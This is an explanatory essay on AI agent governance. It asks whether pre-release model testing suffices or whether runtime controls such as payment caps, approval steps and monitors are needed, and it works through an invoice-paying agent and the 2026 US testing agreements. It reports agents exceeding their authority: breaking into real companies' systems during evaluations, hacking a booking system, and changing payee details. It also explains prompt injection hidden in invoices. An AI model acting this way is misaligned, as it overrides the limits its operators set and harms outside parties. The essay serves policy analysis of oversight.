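# Whether AI security requires controls on autonomous action beyond pre-deployment product testing

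## What release testing covers and what an AI agent does afterwards

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a payment system. Much AI regulation took shape around a simpler product, a model that answers questions, and it centres on release, when the company that developed the model makes it available to people outside. The EU AI Act, for example, attaches many of its duties to "placing on the market", the EU's legal term for first making a product available. An agent goes on acting long after release, often with real permissions. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about whether testing a model before release is enough to secure an agent, or whether rules must also govern what it may do on its own while it runs.

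The disagreement became urgent in 2026. By early May the developer Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company declined to release it publicly. *US to assess new AI models before their release*, an AFP report published in The Star, called Mythos the immediate catalyst for US policy's turn towards government testing. That summer AI agents broke into the systems of real companies. Within weeks the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

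### How an agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. A surrounding program turns it into an agent by giving it information, carrying out the requests it writes and returning the results.

Suppose a firm sets up an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The firm is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and gives it permissions (EU law says "deployer"). It connects the agent to the accounts mailbox, the record of purchase orders, the list of suppliers' bank details and the bank's payment service. An invoice for $4,200 arrives from a paper supplier, and the agent goes through a loop:

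1. It reads the situation. The surrounding program shows the model its instructions (pay valid invoices when they fall due), the tools it may use and the new invoice.
2. It chooses a tool. The model writes a short request to look up the order number printed on the invoice.
3. It acts. The program runs the search.
4. It reads the result. The program adds the purchase order to the text in front of the model, and the loop starts again.

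On the next pass, the model's input shows that the order was also for $4,200, and the model requests the supplier's bank details. On the pass after that, it compares them with the account number on the invoice and requests the payment if they match. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. If the account numbers differ, the model might hold the invoice, write to the supplier, or change the stored details and pay anyway. Which of these it does depends on the model, its instructions and what it has read so far.

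An autonomous action is a step with effects outside the conversation that an agent takes without a person approving that step. The look-ups are not autonomous actions because they change nothing in the outside world. The payment is one if the money leaves without a clerk's approval. If the bank waits for the clerk to press a button, the payment is not autonomous, even if the model writes the same request. Whether an action is autonomous therefore depends partly on the firm's set-up and only partly on the model.

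Small error rates add up because each step builds on the last. If every step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step task would finish without an error about 82% of the time (0.99^20). This is only a rough guide, because an agent can notice and fix an error, and one early misreading can spoil everything that follows.

### What release testing consists of

Release testing, also called pre-deployment testing, is the testing of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. Developers run it differently, but it consists mostly of tests for dangerous abilities, attacks by hired testers and tests of behaviour. It ends with a decision about release.

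A test for dangerous abilities measures what a model could help someone do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a recent test that the testing company Scale AI built with a US government centre. It has 600 dual-use chemistry questions, whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and it measures "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, the most capable of their time. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. More surprisingly, models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, and their willingness to answer did not match the balance of risk and benefit. Scale kept the questions out of circulation, because models learn widely distributed tests. In a test like this, the model supplies answers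 but takes no action itself, so a person would still have to do the chemistry.

Hired testers then attack the model, a practice known as red-teaming, to draw out help or behaviour that the safeguards should prevent. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* compares this work to stress-testing airbags, seatbelts and brakes, and says it looks for unexpected behaviours, routes to misuse and ways a system fails. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the model can do, since refusals no longer hide its abilities, while testing with them on shows how hard those abilities are to reach.

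Behavioural tests, the part of release testing closest to an agent's work, check what the model does when nobody is attacking it. A tester could build a mock accounts office with a fake mailbox and bank, send the same invoice twice, and see whether the model pays it twice. They could also block a payment and see whether the model reports the problem or looks for another way to move the money.

Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first, withhold it entirely, or give access only to chosen outsiders. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, for example, but the National Security Agency reportedly had access and was testing it, according to The Star.

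### The CAISI agreements of May 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main body for testing AI models. It replaced the Biden-era AI Safety Institute. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cited a spokesperson as saying that those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part. Meta was not among the five, so that conclusion depends on which developers count as major.

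NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which government evaluators may examine models before public release, assess them again after deployment, and do joint research with the developers. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the main risks the evaluations address.

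The agreements are voluntary. NIST described "voluntary product improvements" resulting from the testing and claimed no power to delay or refuse a release. The White House followed on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that invites developers to give the government access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea (Roll Call, 2026).

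The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several gaps in voluntary access: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risk. The government has also acted outside the voluntary process at least once. According to the same report, the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

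Outsiders can see little of how the testing works. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about tests and results. In September the White House had still not published the framework it finished in August, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ABC News reported that by November CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

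On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

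### What is settled only after release

The CAISI agreements provide for assessment after deployment, but they are made with developers and concern models. The firm using the invoice agent is not a party to them, although it makes many of the choices that determine what the agent can do.

The tools and permissions a firm gives an agent most directly affect the harm it can do, even when the model and its developer's test results stay the same. One firm might let the agent draft payments that a clerk then sends. Another might let it pay anyone up to $10,000 at a time, make 40 payments a day, and have a manager review the account every five working days. The second firm's agent could pay out up to $2 million between reviews ($10,000 × 40 × 5). Lowering the payment limit to $500 would reduce that to $100,000. If the bank also refuses any payee who is not on an approved list, the agent cannot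 send the money to a stranger.

The agent also reads material written after the tests. Anyone who knows the address can email the accounts mailbox, and an invoice can contain text meant for the agent, such as an instruction to use a new bank account. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text and has to judge which parts to obey. A developer can test how often known examples succeed, but an attacker can study the released product and keep trying new wording.

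Other AI agents will send some of the messages to the mailbox. A supplier may use an agent to chase late payments. If that agent attaches the invoice to an hourly reminder, and the paying agent mistakes each reminder for a new bill, the two can cause repeated payments that neither would have caused alone. Their developers may never have tested them together.

The system also changes after release, for example when the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the firm rewrites the instructions after a complaint, or the bank adds a feature to its payment service. Any of these changes can alter what the agent does, even though the last two involve no new model and so no new release.

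Release testing can still reveal some of what an agent will do after release, because a model carries its tendencies into every firm that uses it. If it often accepts forged invoices in a simulated office, it will probably do so in many real ones, and a developer with a large testing team is much better able to discover this than a firm that only uses the agent to pay its bills.

### Two meanings of "AI security"

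People in this debate use "AI security" to mean two things. One is protecting AI systems from attackers, such as thieves who copy a model or someone who tampers with its training. The other is protecting people from what AI systems do, whether a criminal directs them or they go wrong by themselves.

The Congressional Research Service uses "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems. It describes federal policy as moving from "AI safety", such as building human values into models, to "AI security", such as defending AI against cyberattacks. The June executive order covers both protecting AI systems and preventing harm to others. In it, the White House sought to protect American intellectual property from theft, but it also ordered tests of how well models can attack other people's computers and told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into them. Most of the CAISI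 testing also concerns harm to others.

An attack on an AI system and harm caused by that system can happen together, as when a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent follows it, losing the firm money. Each can also happen alone. A thief who copies a model has breached the developer's security before the model has harmed anyone. An agent that pays the same bill twice costs the firm money with no attacker involved, so stronger defences against intruders would not have helped. The dispute over release testing is mostly about protecting others from the system, but it also concerns protecting the system when a hijacked agent does the damage.

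### Testing, control and limits on development

Proposed rules may cover product testing, an agent's actions or the development of models. Testing a product shows the developer, for example, how often the model pays forged invoices in a mock office, and the developer uses that to decide about release. A control on action limits, checks, records or stops what an agent does while it is running. In the firm's case, the payment cap, the approved list, the clerk's button, a log of every request and a switch that cuts the agent off from the bank are all controls on action. They apply to each payment as it comes up, whatever the tests found. Limits on development apply earlier than either, and restrict which models a company may train, how capable they may become, or under what conditions the company may run them in-house. Running a model inside the company that built it is called internal use,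 and it can begin long before release or happen without one.

The duties also fall on different parties. Release testing is mainly the developer's job. Controls on action have to be set up by the operator, and often by the maker of the tool as well, because a bank, for example, can enforce a payment cap even if the agent's own software fails. Limits on development apply to the developer, and only a government or an agreement among developers can impose them across the industry.

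In practice the categories overlap. A government that requires a test and can forbid release after a bad result has moved from testing to licensing, which section 3(c) of the June order does not authorise. A developer can build controls into the product before it ships, for example by making the agent ask for approval of large payments unless the operator turns that off. The developer can also use a firm's logs to decide what to test for in the next version.

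## The case for relying on release testing, ordinary security and existing law

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that testing a model before release is enough by itself. At a technology summit in Singapore in May 2026, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, both called such testing important but also wanted evidence from after release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. People disagree about who the law should require to act before harm occurs and who it should hold responsible afterwards.

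Two groups see little need for a new body of law on what agents may do. One would require developers to justify a product when they release it. The other doubts that model tests can provide much justification, and would rely on ordinary computer security, industry regulators and liability for harm. The two groups disagree with each other at least as sharply as either disagrees with advocates of new controls.

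### Release as the checkpoint

A few companies train the most capable models, while a great many firms and individuals run agents with them. A regulator can get to know each of those companies, read its test records and ask follow-up questions, as CAISI's evaluators already do by agreement. It cannot do this with every accounts office that connects a model to a bank. Faults are also easier for developers to correct, since a developer can retrain a model once for everyone, while a rule for operators would require each of them to find the fault and guard against it.

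Release can also be irreversible. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards, but an open-weight model is published for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks such models could within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He said users could strip out the safeguards and get help making biological weapons. Release is the last point at which a law-abiding company controls the model. A duty on operators does little to prevent misuse after that, because a criminal who runs an agent is its operator and can switch off any control that gets in the way.

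Russell has also made the best-known argument about the burden of proof. In Singapore he said that AI should follow medicine, aviation and nuclear power, with "the onus on the developer" to show that a system is safe enough to use. AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026) reported that he called for licensing and minimum safety standards for the most advanced systems in a Guardian column in June. In September he answered a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading companies slow down together without stopping. Russell objected that safety requirements should not depend on how much time a slowdown provides. He said that a new aircraft enters service once it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, and he accepted that this might take more than a year. He contrasted this with Boeing launching a new aircraft every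 year and hoping that there had been time to finish the tests (InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) summarises the exchange in Ukrainian).

Under a voluntary agreement, an evaluator who runs out of time without finding anything alarming has no ground for delaying the product, so it can be released even if its safety is still uncertain. If the developer carries the burden of proof, that uncertainty is a reason to wait, and the company that will profit from the release pays for the work of resolving it.

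That work could be considerable. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an agent pays a forged invoice less than once in 1,000 attempts. Even if the agent never fails, the developer needs about 3,000 independent test runs to show this, because an agent with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without failing (0.999^3,000). For a limit of one in a million, the developer needs about three million runs. A clean record over 300 runs rules out only failure rates above about 1%. These figures assume that the test runs resemble the agent's real work.

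Taken literally, a demand for proof could amount to a ban, since nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. Russell's weaker demand is for "safe enough", which implies a threshold. He has said that different harms call for different tolerances, according to Stellar Moments' summary of one of his question-and-answer sessions. Somebody still has to set the thresholds, and if no developer could meet them, the rule would work as a ban until one could. Russell's remark about aircraft suggests that he would accept this.

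Russell wants controls beyond those at release. His proposed licence would apply before companies build frontier systems as well as before they release them, according to a summary by AInauten. He has also suggested putting an unremovable security lock into computer chips for the models that nobody can recall. Someone who thinks release testing should carry most of the legal weight can use his argument about the burden of proof, but can't cite him as a supporter of adding no other controls.

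### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust tests of models

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that most questions about safety cannot be answered without specifying the context in which people use a system. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email a model writes for this purpose may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The harm is in the linked page, which isn't part of the model's input. A developer could make the model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all, which would also block a lot of legitimate work.

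They found the same pattern in biology. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask a model concerns synthetic biology in general, and the hard parts, such as getting materials and growing cells, happen in a laboratory. To avoid ever helping such a person, a model would have to refuse nearly all bioengineering requests.

Their essay is mostly about misuse, but they thought the argument also applied, less strongly, to many accidents and to attacks such as prompt injection. It applies to the invoice agent because a request to pay $4,200 into a new account looks the same whether the paper supplier has changed banks or a fraudster is impersonating it. A phone call to the supplier would settle which it is, but no test of the model includes that call.

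If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a certificate issued at release is much less useful than Russell's supporters suppose. They still saw a use for testing, but they wanted hired testers to find out what new things a model lets attackers do, so that others can prepare, instead of asking whether it can be misused, since the answer is always yes. They also wanted outsiders to lead the work. A developer that built the strongest possible hacking system around its own model might learn that the model is dangerous in a way it cannot fix, and would then be releasing it knowingly, so it is better off not finding out. This is a problem for any scheme in which the developer supplies the evidence, although a regulator could reduce it by choosing the testers.

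Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where it is used, and that choosing between them takes skill. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, because Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed exceptions, such as content that is harmful however it is used. Cullen's point is somewhat persuasive for agents, since a model's tendencies carry over to every firm that uses it.

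In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument more general in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades, because organisations adapt slowly. For policy, they drew on Marchant and Stevens, who described four approaches to governing a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, and liability and resilience, which come mostly after it. Narayanan and Kapoor judged the first two a poor fit for AI because its risks are so hard to establish before people use a system. They thought liability was better, but noted that causes can be hard to prove and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. They put most weight on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working.

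They disagree with Russell about downloadable models. Russell argues that the decision to release such models must be very strict because nobody can recall the copies. They expect strict limits on who may have powerful models to fail, since the technical knowledge has already spread and training costs keep falling. Such limits could also leave many applications dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. They would place defences where attacks arrive, for example in email filters and in the screening of orders for biological materials, and they cautiously favour open releases because defenders need good models too. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. If defences at the targets turn out to be too weak, a government can strengthen them, but it cannot undo the releases. This is the best reason to treat open-weight models more strictly than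 hosted ones, whatever one thinks of tests in general.

### Ordinary security

Narayanan and Kapoor accept controls on agents but object to law that treats agents as a new kind of actor, or that requires one form of supervision for all of them. Their 2025 essay lists many controls, most borrowed from older kinds of engineering. Under the rule of least privilege, a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs, so the invoice agent could read purchase orders but not change the suppliers' bank details. A circuit breaker stops operations when a measure passes a set limit, such as ten payments in an hour. A fail-safe puts a system into a harmless state when it malfunctions. Designers can also make actions reversible, such as by holding each payment for a day.

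Security professionals often go further and say that agents change little for defenders. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were meant to stay in simulated environments. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar observed that the models had exploited common weaknesses such as poor passwords. He concluded that the controls which stop a human intruder also stop an agent, and that the disclosure did not change the standard advice to defenders. He valued safeguards inside the model as an extra layer but preferred controls that work the same way every time.

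In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised part of their position in response to the same summer's incidents. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the security professionals who called this mainly a security failure, and held that known methods would have prevented it. But they did not accept that thirty-year-old methods were enough. As agents grow more capable, they wrote, controlling them will require investment in better methods, usable tools and adoption by companies.

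They also acknowledged having been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and having paid too little attention to the risks that arise while a company develops and evaluates a model. Both errors matter for the case against new rules, because in 2025 they had expected market forces to give companies an adequate incentive in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. A year later, that incentive had proved inadequate at a leading developer with plenty of money and expertise. By September 2026 they wanted standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and they wanted policymakers to make clear that these companies are liable for what their agents do.

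The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, disputes this argument's premise. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it denies that control can make advanced AI safe enough without alignment, the effort to give a model aims that match people's. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that, at present, an extra dollar spent on control probably prevents more incidents than one spent on alignment. Both claims could be true if control works well for today's agents but fails for much more capable ones.

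### Existing law

Much existing law applies to agents without mentioning them. Banks, airlines and hospitals have regulators whose rules hold whether a person or a program does the work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their 2025 essay that aviation regulators kept their safety standards when AI arrived rather than lowering them to encourage its use. Where no special regulator exists, a person who is harmed can sue. The European Commission likewise considers its own rules sufficient for agents.

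The simplest argument for relying on liability is that firms already answer for the people who act for them. If an employee signs a contract in a company's name, the contract binds the company. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the same should hold when an AI system signs one, and TidBITS' *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* endorsed the argument in July 2026. If companies could blame faulty software, they would have a reason to replace people with AI just to escape responsibility. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, seems to agree. He refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026).

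*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai, 2026) draws on the common law of agency, the court-made rules that apply when one person, the principal, agrees that another will act for them and keeps the right to control how. Judges have applied these rules to brokers, managers and ship's captains for centuries. One attraction is that the rules do not depend on a technical definition of an AI agent, which a legislature might get wrong or which might be out of date within a year.

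Liability is harder to settle in a specific case. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Under strict liability, the person who lost the place would have to show only that the agent caused the loss. Under a reasonable-care standard, that person would also have to show that somebody failed to take sensible precautions, and would have to decide whom to accuse: the user who made an innocent request, the company that made the model, or the company that turned it into an agent. People disagree about which standard should apply, and a court could divide the blame.

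The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when everyone has been careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that an agent will harm outsiders. Under a pure negligence rule, a careful company could keep causing some damage and owe nothing for it. Strict liability would make the company pay, which would give it a reason to reduce the damage further or use fewer agents.

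Kolt (2026) also starts from agency law but argues that AI agents require new legal and technical infrastructure. Human agents are usually kept honest through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt warns that these methods might not work on AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. A weekly review that would catch a clerk's mistakes early could come after an AI agent has already made hundreds of mistaken payments.

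### The cost of new rules

Those who resist new controls on agents also object that the controls would make agents less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that if a person must approve every action, automation loses most of its benefit. Either the person starts approving actions without checking them, or a competitor with a less safe system takes the business. If the invoice firm's agent makes 40 payments a day and a clerk needs three minutes to check each one, the checking takes two hours a day, which may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

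They also worried that laws would create categories that are too broad. A law may call all AI in insurance "high-risk", although some systems decide claims and others only turn scanned forms into text. Another may single out fully automated decisions and ignore degrees of partial automation. Firms would then have little reason to build a good system for referring doubtful cases to a person, because they would face the same paperwork as a firm with no supervision.

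Small operators would probably suffer most, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a firm of any size. A required yearly audit costing $20,000 would add $2 to each payment for a firm whose agent makes 10,000 payments a year, but $50 for a firm whose agent makes 400. The owner of the smaller firm would probably go back to paying bills by hand. A legislature could exempt small firms, but a small firm's agent can still do serious harm if it has broad permissions.

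Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but warn against protecting existing arrangements for their own sake. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. The same reasoning counts against Russell's willingness to wait for certification, since a useful system helps nobody while it awaits approval.

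These arguments leave room for some rules. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation versus adoption a false choice. They say American drone use grew rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear requirements in 2016, because businesses then knew what they had to do. The objection is strong against mandatory approval of every step but weak against a spending cap, which costs a firm almost nothing once set.

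### Who would supervise the agents

Critics say that both approaches leave agents to run unsupervised. Russell's best answer is that approval before release can cover a system's conduct as well as its knowledge. According to Stellar Moments, he wants "behavioural red lines", meaning things an AI system must never do, and wants developers to show before deployment that their systems will not cross them. He does not think fines after a disaster are an adequate substitute. To show that an agent will not cross these lines, a developer would have to build in whatever supervision the agent needed, such as a monitor that halts it near a forbidden action.

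This works best for prohibitions that mean the same thing everywhere, such as a ban on a model copying itself to other computers. It works less well for the invoice agent, since no developer can certify the payment limit that an unknown firm will choose later. A regulator could approve the model on condition that operators keep payments below a certain size, but that condition would itself be a control on action. Long tasks are another difficulty. According to Computer Weekly, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University told the Singapore summit that an agent can carry out thousands of steps over 20 or 30 hours while its surroundings keep changing.

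Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the critics confuse supervision with approval. An operator who doesn't approve every step can still monitor the agent, have it refer uncertain cases to a person, or let it act freely only where someone can reverse the result. Finlay suggested that companies decide how closely to watch an agent based on the stakes of its task, whether anyone can undo its actions, and what permissions it has. The firm that runs the agent knows these things better than a legislature, and if it must pay for any damage, it has a reason to use that knowledge.

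The threat of lawsuits gives a firm less reason to be careful if it could not pay a large claim, and no reason if the victims cannot work out whose agent harmed them. It also did not lead OpenAI to take adequate precautions before its agents reached Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan now hope that standards for running AI companies will achieve some of what that threat did not. If a government made those standards compulsory, they would be new law, but they would regulate how a company organises its work, not the individual steps its agents take.

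## The case for controls on what released systems do

Supporters of controls on action think that rules about how a company organises its work leave a gap, because such rules may do nothing to stop a particular harmful step. They want a check that operates when the agent takes the step. Put together from several authors, their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's effects depend on its permissions and surroundings, and no release test contains all of these.
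2. People can give even a well-behaved model too much authority, because authority belongs to the deployment and not to the model.
3. Attackers and circumstances change after release.
4. Nobody can undo some of the things an agent does.

Therefore, some control must operate when the agent acts.

All four premises are true of at least some agents, but each supports less than it first seems to.

### Permissions and surroundings

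*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's essay, describes a system that can output only two labels, "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". The system can only classify pictures, however capable its model is, but the same model can move money if somebody connects it to a bank.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes what an agent's tools allow it to do from how far its designers let it work without its user. Both vary from one set-up to the next. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do little damage even if it runs unwatched all day, while one with many tools may stop to ask for advice before using them.

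According to Computer Weekly, Tabassi told the Singapore summit that evaluators can usually judge a language model by comparing inputs with outputs, whereas an agent's environment changes in response to what the agent does. If the invoice agent questions a bill, the supplier might reply with a corrected invoice and a threat to stop deliveries. A tester who builds a mock supplier has to guess that reply in advance.

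A developer cannot test every case before release. Ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations (2^10), and different payment limits add more. But many of those combinations are similar, and a developer can test the few that most customers use.

A bigger weakness is that the invoice firm can test what the developer cannot. It could run the agent beside its clerk for a month with the payment tool disconnected, then compare their choices. Rebecca Finlay similarly advises companies to begin with lower-risk pilots. Such a trial is still testing before the agent acts, so the dependence on surroundings is partly an argument for more testing by someone other than the developer. That dependence also does not show that the state must impose a control.

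### Behaviour and authority

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) base their case on the distinction between a model's behaviour and its authority. Behaviour is what the model tends to do in a given situation. Authority is what the people it works for have allowed it to do, along with what their systems will let it do. They argue that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority, because alignment is a property of the model, while authority depends on where and how somebody deploys the model.

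An agent can end up with too much authority without anyone having decided to grant it. Companies designed their access controls for employees, who are registered by someone, and for conventional software, whose possible actions an engineer can list by reading the code. An agent may exist for only one task, and it chooses its actions as it goes. Anyone who can call a model over the internet can create an agent, so the security department may not know that it exists. A common shortcut is to let the agent use an employee's login, but the logs then record its actions as that employee's. Another is to give it access to the payments service, but a rule about which services an agent may use doesn't limit which payments it may make.

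Even a perfectly aligned model would need limits on the payments it can make. It would try to refuse any payment that the firm did not want, but it could lack facts it needs, such as whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine. The firm's owners may also reserve some decisions for themselves, which is why an honest and able junior clerk still can't sign a million-dollar contract. Better models may reduce the problem of missing facts, but the owners will still have to choose which decisions to reserve.

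The separation is less clear in practice than Oswal and Cadeddu's formula suggests. How much authority a model should have depends on how it behaves. A firm might reasonably set a $10,000 payment limit for a model that pays one forged invoice in 100,000, and a much lower limit for a model that pays one in 100. The firm needs test results to tell these models apart. Limits on authority also don't prevent bad conduct within those limits, since an agent with permission to write to customers can still insult them.

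Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, a company that builds a control layer of the kind they recommend. It is running in a few private pilots, and they report no measured outcomes. They say a firm can do without such a layer and rely on checks inside the agent's own program if the agent has a small, fixed set of possible actions, deals with no outside parties, and will never have to prove its conduct to anyone who distrusts the firm. An invoice agent with three tools meets the first condition but not the other two, because it deals with suppliers, and one of them will eventually dispute a payment.

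The break-in at Hugging Face can be read as a failure to limit the agents' authority. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, criticises the panic that followed and attributes the episode to agents that OpenAI had not properly restricted. Trumbull (2026), in *An ethicist's take*, uses the same case to argue that people worry too much about whether AI systems share human goals and too little about the methods those systems may use. He wants companies and policymakers to decide beforehand what an agent may not treat as a tool. This would limit the agent's authority even when its goal is harmless, as when an agent breaks into a computer to do well on a test.

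### Change after release

Computer Weekly reported that Tabassi called the evidence from current AI testing "thin" and asked for continuous evidence-gathering instead of one-time certification. She wants people to monitor systems in use, report incidents and observe behaviour outside the laboratory. Finlay added that incident reports remain hard to compare without common standards.

Even a small rewording can change how an agent behaves. Oswal and Cadeddu give the example of a tool's description, the short text that the model reads when choosing which tool to use. If a software supplier changes "prepares a payment for approval" to "prepares a payment", the agent may begin to use the tool differently, even though the code and version number are the same.

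But everything on Tabassi's list is evidence of what agents are doing, and somebody still has to act on it to control them. A developer that hosts its model could respond to each new attack by retraining the model or adding a filter, which amounts to repeating the release test more often. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which sets out research priorities, separates evidence from control, with one chapter on risk assessment and another covering control, monitoring and intervention.

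Controls on action can limit losses before a developer corrects a model. If a fraudster finds wording that fools the invoice agent and the developer takes a week to correct the model, the firm is exposed for that week. A payment cap limits the loss during that time, whatever the wording. But attackers learn about controls too. A fraudster who knows that the firm pays anything under $500 without a check can send ten invoices for $490. Controls on action therefore need continuing evidence that they work, as models do.

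### Actions that nobody can undo

The firm can reverse a change the invoice agent makes to the supplier list, but it cannot undo the disclosure if the agent emails its confidential prices to a competitor. After an irreversible action like this, monitoring can only help prevent later incidents, and a lawsuit can at best recover money.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe a false alarm, which they date to 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good illustration of why a check should come before an irreversible step, but it is weaker evidence for a new rule, because the computers had no authority to launch anything.

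An irreversible action needs a control only if the damage would be serious. Sending a thank-you email is irreversible but does not need approval, and neither do an invoice agent's look-ups. This leaves a fairly short list of actions to guard, such as payments to new accounts, deletion of records and disclosure of secrets.

However, a list of single actions can miss harm that builds up over many steps. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that people can recognise and exclude harmful individual actions when they build an agent, but cannot be confident about a sequence of thousands or millions of them. Suppose the invoice agent repeatedly holds back a small supplier's bills, each time for a defensible reason. The firm could reverse any one of these decisions on the day, but the supplier may be bankrupt by the time anyone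 looks at them together.

### Who should impose the control

The four premises make a good case for some check at the moment a system acts, if the possible damage is serious and permanent and no test can rule it out. The case also depends on the control working and on its drawbacks being smaller than the harm it prevents.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all four premises and still leave the choice of controls mostly to the firms that run agents, not the state. Justifying a legal duty also requires showing that the people who set an agent's permissions will not bear enough of the loss. If the invoice agent overpays, its own firm loses the money, but if it breaks into a supplier's computer to confirm a bank account, the supplier is harmed and the firm may never hear of it. Hugging Face was an outsider like the supplier. The case for compulsory limits is therefore much stronger for what agents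 do to outsiders than for how much they can pay from their own firm's money.

### Levels of autonomy

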